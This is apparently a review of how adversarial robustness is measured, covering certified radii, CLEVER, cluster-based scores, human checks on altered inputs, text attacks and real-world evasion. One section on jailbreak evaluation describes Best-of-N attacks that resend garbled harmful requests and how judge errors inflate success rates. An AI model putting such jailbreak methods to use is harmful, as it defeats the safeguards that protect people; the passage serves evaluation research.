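Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. In their experiments they set p′ to its largest possible value, 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

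The proof uses the worst classifier consistent with the votes, which has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image a distance d toward that boundary lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. The probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). A real network may resist larger changes, but the vote shares alone aren't enough to prove it.

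Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure uses 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit for p. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 97,900 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 97.8%. Φ⁻¹(0.978) is about 2.0, so the certified radius is 0.5 · 2.0, or 1.0. A change of that size could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

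Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers ordinary accuracy. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, so certified accuracy is zero beyond that distance, however robust the classifier is. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, or about 15 hours for all 500.

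### What certified accuracy covers

With smoothing, a test image counts toward certified accuracy if its label is correct and its certified radius is at least as large as the budget. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network run once on an image without noise. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because it comes from a sample of votes.

Taking 100,000 votes per picture is too slow for everyday use. With 100 votes, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can't make another label win but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the classifier usually abstains.

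A certificate is also limited by the norm it uses. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ℓ2 radius of r also covers ℓ1 changes up to r, but ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, where d is the number of entries in the input. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 entries, so a radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes of only two thirds of a brightness level. Covering RobustBench's budget of 4 levels this way would take a radius of about 6.1, and certified accuracy in the table is already down to 12% at 3.0.

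The paper's main argument is that users may mistake a certificate for evidence that an input is safe. Unlike test images, inputs in deployment have no known correct label, so a certificate shows only that no nearby input gets a different label. An attacker who changes an image enough can move it into a region where the wrong label has a clear majority, and the altered image then gets a certificate too. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial inputs can and can't be, so only trusted people should see them.

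This doesn't undermine certified accuracy as a test score, because the tester checks the labels. And if the attacker can't exceed the budget, a certificate is useful even without the correct label. Suppose a received image has a certified radius larger than the budget. The original image must lie within that radius, so the classifier gives both images the same label. The attack can't have changed the answer, though the answer may have been wrong for the original too. A certificate offers no such assurance against an attacker who makes larger changes or rotates the picture.

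*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification, arguing that resistance to norm-bounded attacks is a minimum requirement for security-critical systems and that proofs end the cycle of defences and new attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They support this prediction about users' behaviour with reasoning and an analogy with privacy guarantees.

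### Averaging the certified radius

Many papers reduce their certificates to one number, the average certified radius. This is the mean certified radius over all test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found ten conference papers that claimed the best results so far with a customised model. Seven based the claim on this average alone, without higher certified accuracy at every radius.

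Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily large average certified radius if the tester collects enough votes. One of their examples has two equally common classes and σ = 1. The constant classifier is right on half of the inputs, while a second classifier is right on every input and labels 90% of the noisy copies correctly.

| Votes per input | Constant classifier | 90% correct votes on every input |
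|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice, although neither classifier has changed. With the usual 100,000 votes, the formula gives the constant classifier an average of about 1.9 and the other about 1.3. Yet at a radius of 1, certified accuracy is 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other.

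The average behaves this way because the radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. An input with p below 0.5 for the correct label adds nothing to the average, so a developer who wants a high average has little reason to work on hard inputs.

To test whether neglecting hard inputs pays, Sun and colleagues did it deliberately. They discarded hard training images, showed the network the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that could still fool it on those. The table compares the result on CIFAR-10, with σ at 0.5, with plain training on noisy images and with CAT-RS, the method with the best earlier average:

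| Training | Average radius | Certified at 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The network with the highest average is the least accurate of the three at radii of 0 and 0.25. It does do better at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, and a user who expects large changes might well prefer it. But the average, like the areas under other robustness curves, doesn't show this trade-off between small and large radii. Here it also depends on how many votes the tester collected.

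Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the average and suggest reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius or the distribution of p over the test set, measured with many votes. If one classifier has a larger share of inputs above every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it ranks higher no matter how many votes a later user collects.

### CLEVER: estimating the steepest slope

An average certified radius at least consists of proven distances. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates a safe distance for each input. It starts from the margin, the raw score of the predicted class minus that of another class. Suppose the margin is 6 and can't fall by more than 4 per unit of distance anywhere nearby. Then it takes a change of at least 6/4, or 1.5, to bring the margin to zero. For all the other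 classes together:

safe distance = the smallest value, over the other classes, of margin / steepest slope nearby

If the steepest slope is exact, this is a lower bound within the region it covers. The gradient gives the slope at any one point easily, but finding the steepest slope would mean searching a region with thousands of dimensions.

CLEVER therefore samples 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the input and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. Under extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, such batch maxima can follow only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues fit the family that has a finite upper end and use that end as their estimate of the steepest slope. This requires 512,000 gradients for each input and each alternative class, compared with 1,000 gradients for a 1,000-step PGD attack, so doing without an attack doesn't necessarily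 save computation.

The average CLEVER score was usually below the average distance that attacks found, as a lower bound should be. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average score was 0.072 and the average attack distance was 0.195, both in ℓ2. But when Carlini and Wagner's attack aimed for the least likely class on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, it found a change smaller than the score on 25% of the images, so the score can't have been a lower bound for those images. Weng and colleagues say that it was too high by only a fairly small amount. On two other ImageNet networks, at most 4% of the scores were too high.

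### Goodfellow's objection

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that CLEVER estimates a bound but doesn't prove one. Its example is an ordinary, vulnerable network with an added first step that rounds each pixel up to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely changes the picture, and adversarial inputs still exist. But the rounded value stays flat between levels and then jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every sampled point, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

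CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, but Goodfellow showed that it can fail on those too. He replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function satisfy CLEVER's assumptions, and he could make the ramps so narrow that the samples would almost certainly miss them. He also pointed out that digital computers round every number, so the functions they compute have jumps anyway, and that a network's internal units can saturate until their computed gradient is exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user with a high score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

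*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) answers part of this. CLEVER uses raw scores, so it avoids the saturation that can occur when they are converted to probabilities. It also samples many random points, and some are likely to fall outside a small masked region. The paper handles steps with no usable gradient, such as rounding, as a separate problem. This helps a tester who knows the step is there, but it doesn't prevent the silent failures that Goodfellow described.

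### Distances between clusters

ROBY and RDI need far less computation because they use only ordinary test images. Both use the features that a network computes near its output to measure how tightly the images of each class cluster and how far apart the clusters are. Tight, widely separated clusters should leave more room between an image and the decision boundary.

In the version by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, the score for a pair of classes is:

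ROBY = spread of class 1 + spread of class 2 − distance between their centres

The final score averages this over all pairs, and lower is better. (The formula in the paper's text uses compactness where it should use spread, which would penalise tight clusters, but the pseudocode uses spread.) Chen and colleagues tested ten networks on each of three datasets and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 between ROBY and the success rate of PGD.

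Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, had less success with ROBY. On their MNIST networks, for instance, it ranked MobileNetV2 last of six, while the attacks ranked it second. They blame the way ROBY rescales distances separately within each network, which makes the results hard to compare. Their own score is:

RDI = (between − within) / max(between, within)

Here "within" is the average distance from an image's features to the centre of its predicted class, and "between" is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. If "within" is 3 and "between" is 5, RDI is 2/5, or 0.4. RDI ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

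Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) and one dataset of spoken commands, with five to seven networks for each. For the images, they averaged each network's accuracy under PGD, a similar many-step attack called RFGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack and Square Attack. RDI ranked the networks in the same order as accuracy under attack on all six datasets. A random ranking of six networks would match only 1 time in 720. Computing RDI took 4.43 seconds on average, compared with 133.39 seconds for PGD.

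### Judging a score by the attacks it replaces

Song and colleagues validated RDI with weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ budget was 0.1, or about 25/255, three times the usual budget. But PGD took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most a quarter of the budget from its starting point. Square Attack made 200 queries, compared with up to 5,000 in AutoAttack. PGD left the six undefended networks with accuracies between 9% and 27%.

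A strong attack would probably have reduced all six networks' accuracy to zero. The ordinary ResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at less than a third of this budget. If all six networks have a true robust accuracy of zero, RDI has no true order to recover at this budget. The order it closely reproduced would instead reflect how much each network slowed down a short attack. That order could still match real differences at smaller budgets, but these tests can't show whether it does.

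Chen and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. On Fashion-MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, PGD failed on up to 20% of the images for some undefended networks, whereas the ordinary network in Durgule's study of the same dataset fell to 0% accuracy at a budget of only 0.1.

Validation of this kind can even favour the worse of two scores. Suppose one network masks its gradients, so that its accuracy is 80% under the chosen attacks but its true robust accuracy is 5%. A score that wrongly rates the network as robust will match the attack results, while one that correctly rates it as fragile will have a lower correlation with them. Adding more networks to the same test cannot reveal what the attacks miss, because the scores are still judged against those attacks.

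### Better tests for attack-free scores

On networks small enough for exact methods to finish in reasonable time, the results would give a standard that misses no adversarial examples within the budget, at least for networks of that size. For larger networks, bounds can settle some comparisons. If an attack lowers network A's accuracy to 30% and a proof guarantees at least 40% for network B at the same budget, then B is more robust at that budget, and a score that ranks A above B is wrong.

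Adversarially trained networks allow a rougher check, since they usually keep far more accuracy under strong attacks than undefended networks do. Chen and colleagues report ROBY scores for both kinds. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved the scores of nine networks out of ten, which they count as a success. But the changes were small compared with the differences between designs. The undefended ResNet-101 scored 0.209, better than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks. Unless the training failed almost completely, ROBY ranked most of these networks in the wrong order.

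Broken defences can test for the opposite error, where a score rates a fragile network as robust. For example, a good score should rate k-winners-take-all as fragile, since Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Weng and colleagues tried CLEVER on defensive distillation, which *On Extensions of CLEVER* lists as a masking technique. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised the average ℓ2 CLEVER score by 81%, while the average distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack rose by 46%. On MNIST, the increases were 20% and 3%. These gaps give reason to suspect that CLEVER overrated the defence, but they don't prove it, because an attack's distances are only upper bounds. A direct measure of masking, like the one *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes, could flag such networks without a custom attack, though it would need the same validation.

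Testers can also build pairs of networks whose relative robustness they know in advance. For example, network A could round every pixel to the nearest brightness level before running an undefended classifier, while network B magnifies each pixel's deviation from the nearest level a hundredfold before running the same classifier. Pixels in ordinary 8-bit images have no such deviations, so A and B compute identical features for these images and get the same RDI and ROBY scores. But if an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4 of a level, the rounding in A cancels every change, while B magnifies the changes to as much as 40 levels.

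A and B get the same result on any score that uses only the features of unaltered images. Real networks are unlikely to differ this neatly, and RDI may work well for comparing ordinary networks with similar training. Song and colleagues also suggest building RDI into training, to make networks robust with less computation than adversarial training needs. Training could then raise a network's RDI by rearranging its clusters without making it any harder to attack, and the developer would need a strong attack or a proof to find out.

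## Checks on the test inputs and their labels

Attacks and certificates both use the original test label as the correct answer, even though a change within the budget can alter the right answer, as in the earlier example with the strips. People have to look at the altered versions of real inputs to find out how often this happens.

### Changes that alter the true answer

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of failure. In a sensitivity failure, the more familiar kind, the classifier's answer changes although the true label stays the same. In an invariance failure, the true label changes and the classifier keeps its old answer, so the score counts a wrong answer as robust.

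Guarding against one failure can cause the other. Suppose the nearest image that people would read as a different digit is at distance 0.35 from a test image. A network that keeps its correct answer on the test image for every change up to 0.4 must get that nearby image wrong. A network trained only up to 0.3 can get it right, but a meaningless change of 0.38, such as specks in the background, may then fool it. A norm can't separate these cases, because the meaningless change is larger than the one that alters the digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always agrees with people would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label a new image correctly by copying its nearest neighbour's label.

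They tested this on handwritten digits. Their program takes a test image, finds the closest image of another class (allowing small rotations and shifts), and moves the test image toward it as far as the limit allows. It doesn't use a classifier. They made 100 images this way for each limit, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

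| Permitted change | New label, automated | New label, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | not reported |

Mądry and colleagues used the same 0.3 limit for digits, so a standard limit was large enough to change the true label of at least a fifth of the images.

One network in the study came with a valid proof that it keeps the correct original label on 87% of the test set under every change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images for that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time. If 87% of images keep their label under every allowed change, and 88% have an allowed change that alters the true answer, then at least 75% meet both conditions, and the network is wrong on the altered versions.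 A classifier that always agreed with people could keep the original label on at most 12% of the handmade set, so a certified accuracy of 87% at this limit is a bad sign.

Undefended networks did better on this test than defended ones. Among images whose label had changed at a budget of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51%. A defence called Binary-ABS, which has a published robust accuracy of 60% at that budget, agreed on 8%. Networks trained against larger changes generally did worse. Rotating and shifting the training digits helped, but not enough to match the undefended network. These percentages come from small sets of images, but every defence tested did worse than the undefended network.

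### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

Handwritten digits are unusual because networks can withstand large changes to them. For small colour photographs, the usual limit on changes is only 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked whether changes this small can alter what people see. They used a CIFAR-10 network that set a record at the time, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

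Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The three people then classified the originals. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object.

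If the three people had classified the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fit curves to the results of networks trained with more and more computation, and these curves level off at about 90% too. They treat the match as support for both figures, but it is weaker support than it seems. An overall average of 90.46% means that people got about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images right. Their accuracy on the originals of those images was somewhere between 85% and 89% (the paper gives the fall as 25%, which could be relative or in points). So even without an attack, their errors on these images would have accounted for three or four of the 9.5 points lost. Also, AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, and a search for images that fool people would probably have lowered the human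 figure, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

The study suggests an upper limit on the standard score for a classifier that always agrees with people. Such a classifier would lose a point wherever an allowed change alters what people see. It could score at most about 93% if all 727 invalid images are cases of this, or about 97% if only the deceptive ones are. More searching could only lower these limits. A network could score above them only by giving answers that people would call wrong, as the certified digit network did.

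Invalid images may become more common as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on robust networks produced images that fooled people more easily. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a reply to the first re-evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere", gives a more recent example. With the changes kept within 8/255, people at a lecture mostly saw what the attacker intended, such as a road in place of a house. They chose from a short list of classes, so this informal test shows that such changes exist but not how common they are.

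A change to an image can be obvious without altering the label. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people photographs covered with geometric masks, 25 at each level of difficulty, and average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. Several of the networks did much worse, some of them from the easy level on. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images had been altered by up to 8/255, which measures how noticeable the changes are but not whether they alter the label.

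Reznik and Sipper (2026) compared robust networks with people directly in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They had 60 people choose between two categories for each image. Across 17 robust ImageNet classifiers, added to an initial four, a model agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The gap is large, because with two options guessing would produce agreement about half the time. The study measures how robust networks categorise images, and doesn't show how many benchmark images are invalid.

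### The same pictures with different pixel values

Even if every label is right, robust accuracy depends on features of the data that hardly affect ordinary accuracy. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made new versions of CIFAR-10 by pushing each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, away from the middle:

new value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

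At level p = 2, nothing changes. At level 8, a value of 0.7 becomes 0.90 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0.10. The pictures look harsher, but people can still recognise them. At each level, the researchers trained one network in the ordinary way and another with PGD, and attacked the second with 10-step PGD at 8/255:

| Level | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
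|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The ordinary network loses less than 2 points of clean accuracy between the original and level 8, while the PGD-trained network gains 35 points of robust accuracy.

For example, suppose one pixel distinguishes two classes, with a value of 0.52 in one and 0.48 in the other. An attacker can cross the midpoint with a change of just over 0.02, which is within the budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). At level 8 the values become 0.72 and 0.28, so the attacker needs a change of more than 0.22, far above the budget. The best possible clean accuracy stays the same because the transformation can be undone.

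Neither the distance between classes nor a weak attack fully explains the differences in robustness. Ding and colleagues built two versions of the handwritten digits with the same average distance between classes, yet networks resisted 89.6% of attacks on one and 98.5% on the other. They also used a proof method, which doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. At a budget of 0.3, it certified 97.0% of test digits when every pixel was purely black or white, but only 62.3% with the original greys.

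A dataset can be harder to classify but easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy, and PGD training gave 65.3% robust accuracy. When outlines replaced the pictures, clean accuracy fell to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose to 86.6%. Someone who saw only the two robust accuracies might conclude that the second defence was much better, although both results came from PGD training.

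Scores from two datasets can't be compared directly, even at the same budget, because they depend on how far apart the classes are, how the pixel values are distributed and how many altered images are still valid, as well as on the quality of the defence. Brightness also affects robust accuracy, which varied widely when Ding and colleagues lightened or darkened CIFAR-10, although ordinary accuracy barely changed. A developer whose camera or lighting differs from the benchmark's should therefore train and test again on her own images.

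### Word substitutions

Replacing a word is always visible, so attacks on text can't rely on changes too small to notice. Many swap words for synonyms, on the assumption that this preserves the meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on reviews that a classifier labels positive or negative. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative and the attack counted as a success, although many readers would agree with the new label.

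For each attack and set of reviews, ten paid raters scored each of 100 successful examples on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set 4 as the minimum acceptable average, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's texts, 32% of GeneticAttack's, and 38% overall.

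The grammar figures are shares of texts, but the meaning figures are averages, which don't show how many texts failed. An average of 3.28 could come from many mediocre substitutions or from a mixture of good and terrible ones. Preserving the meaning is also different from preserving the label. A review may become less enthusiastic and still be positive, while replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) checks whether attacks preserve labels, using both human judgements and automatic measures. Most of the attacks it covers fooled the classifiers but didn't properly preserve the original label.

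Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the required similarity between swapped words and between whole passages until raters on average agreed that the meaning survived, and rejected any substitution that added a grammar error:

| Reviews | Success before | Success after | Meaning before | Meaning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
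| Movie Review | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The attack's success rate fell by at least 71 points on each dataset, and on Yelp the average rating was still slightly under 4. But the strict rules probably block some good substitutions along with the bad ones, and an attack that rewrites whole sentences might succeed more often.

The rules for valid changes also affected which attack looked stronger. TextFooler had the higher published success rates, but when both searches used TextFooler's original rules on the film reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's published lead came from accepting worse substitutions, although its search needs less than a fortieth as many queries as GeneticAttack's.

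Some adversarial sentences are valid. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) applied 14 attacks to a standard set of language tasks and had crowd workers check the results, and the language models of the time still did poorly on them. This shows that the weakness is real, but not how often an attack on a new sentence would produce a valid sentence that fools the model.

### Errors by automatic judges

A language model's free-text answers have no fixed labels to compare them with. To score jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a model comply with a harmful request, testers usually have a second language model, the judge, decide whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate therefore includes the judge's mistakes.

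*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from four models under five attacks. One judge had flagged all the answers as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are consistent with its statement that the most harmless rating was the most common.) On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, the accuracy of four other judges was often close to 50%. The HarmBench judge, for example, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

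The comparison with a coin flip applies to flagged answers, which are the hard cases. The judges would probably do much better on all answers, because most are obvious refusals. But testers count flagged answers as successes, so errors on them inflate the success rate.

Such errors most inflate the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that may send 10,000 slightly garbled versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags a single answer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. In the paper's main example, correcting for these errors moves Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

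Multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, corrects for false positives. If the judge flags 60 of 100 answers to one attack with 70% precision, 42 are real successes. If it flags 50 of 100 answers to another attack with 90% precision, 45 are real, so the second attack is more successful. Using the same precision for both would have left the first ahead.

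The judge may also have missed some successes. If 10% of the 40 attempts that it called failures had actually succeeded, the total for the first attack would be 42 + 4, or 46, which puts it ahead again. In general:

true success rate = reported rate · precision + (1 − reported rate) · missed share

Here the missed share is the proportion of reported failures that were really successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate it because people rated only the flagged answers. Its corrected rates may therefore be too low, and its corrected ranking of the attacks could still change.

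Collecting several flagged answers per request makes a reported success more credible. If the judge has 70% precision and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three flagged answers is harmful is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that is wrong about one answer to a request is likely to be wrong about others. Adding judges doesn't guarantee correct labels either. On several requests, the judges in the study agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

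### Scores after removing invalid inputs

Bartoldson and colleagues report a second score without the 727 invalid images. The same results give three possible figures:

| Treatment of the 727 images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 7,371 / 10,000 | 73.71% |
| Remove | 7,371 / 9,273 | 79.49% |
| Count as correct | 8,098 / 10,000 | 80.98% |

Removing an image discards an input whose robustness is unknown. The attack found an invalid change, but a different change might make the network misclassify the image while leaving its label correct. The right score is 73.71% if such a change exists for all 727 originals and 80.98% if it exists for none. The best remedy is to attack those originals again, rejecting invalid results until the search finds a valid error or reaches its set limit. Where that takes too much computation, a report should give the whole range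 of possible scores.

Checking only the failures, as this study did, misses cases where the network keeps an answer that has become wrong. The certified digit network would have passed such a check easily, since it gave the original label on 96 of 100 altered images. Testers should also show people a random sample of the altered images on which the network kept its original answer. If people agree on a new label, testers should count the network's answer as correct only if it matches. If people can't agree on a label, testers should leave the image out.

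To compare two networks on the same inputs, testers should remove an original from both test sets if it became invalid for either network.

A report should state how many altered inputs people checked, how many invalid inputs were scored as errors and how many as correct, and the score before any inputs were removed. It should also give the number of raters and the rule for calling an input invalid. The raters should classify the original inputs too, mixed in with the altered ones, so that testers don't blame the attack for images that people misread even when unaltered.

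## Security systems in use and official demands for a score

A laboratory score may not predict how a deployed system will fare under attack, even if the test inputs are valid and the labels are correct. A direct test would record the scores of many classifiers before deployment and then count the successful attacks on each. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined how people evade detectors in practice. It didn't relate scores to later incidents, so its evidence is about whether laboratory attacks resemble real ones.

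### What attackers do

In August 2022, the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a company may not notice or report an attack that got past its classifier.

A security company then gave the researchers the logs of its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of web pages and sent human analysts 9,174 that it was unsure about. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial inputs. The rest were unlike the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

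The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some combined several. The phishers changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped the image (20), left out the name (16) or left out the logo (13). None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. The sample also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so an attack that made it classify a page as harmless with high confidence would never have reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it can't show that sophisticated attacks are rare. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence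 of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues and adds no new count of incidents.

A good score under PGD is little evidence that a classifier can handle blurred logos, because blurring changes an image far more than the usual PGD limits allow. The score is more relevant to an attacker who makes small changes by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as trying random changes and keeping the best. If a strong gradient attack fails within certain limits, random changes within the same limits will probably fail too.

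### What practitioners worry about

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys that asked the people who build these systems about adversarial inputs. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies, most of which were mainly worried about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general response was "Why do so?" That year, the head of AI at the security company Sophos said he saw no case for giving adversarial inputs priority, because many simpler attacks already get past detection.

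That is a sensible way to spend a limited security budget, but it may not explain all of the indifference. In another 2022 study, Bieringer and colleagues found that most of the developers they interviewed didn't understand the subject well enough to secure their systems, so low concern is poor evidence that the risk is low.

Researchers rarely study the systems that attackers care about. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included experiments on real systems.

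### One classifier inside a larger system

A laboratory test usually attacks one classifier, but a real attacker also has to get past the defences around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of spam defence at Facebook. The first checks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of classifier researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught her, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

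Attackers also face obstacles outside the classifier. Miao (2023) found that a published evasion technique still worked on one of the two classifiers in Google's updated phishing detector, but a phishing page has to get past both. The page then has to deceive a person, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out that technical studies typically stop once the page has evaded the detector.

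The system around a classifier can make an attack easier than the laboratory score suggests, as well as harder. In one case that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, the attack targeted the step that prepares an image for classification. That step turned the image into a picture of something else, which the classifier then labelled correctly, so improving the classifier's robust accuracy wouldn't have stopped the attack.

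### Changes that have to work

A norm treats an input as a list of numbers that an attacker can alter freely. A malware author has to alter a program, and the numbers that the classifier sees follow from that. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four things that a realistic test has to specify:

- the changes the attacker can make, such as adding code but not removing it;
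- what the altered object must still do;
- how plausible it must look to someone who inspects it;
- which kinds of preprocessing it must survive, such as the removal of unused code.

Real changes also have side effects. To give malware one feature of a harmless app, an attacker may have to insert a block of working code that brings other features with it. Suppose the intended feature lowers the detector's suspicion score by 3 but the other features raise it by 2. The score falls by only 1, while a test that changed only the intended feature would show a drop of 3.

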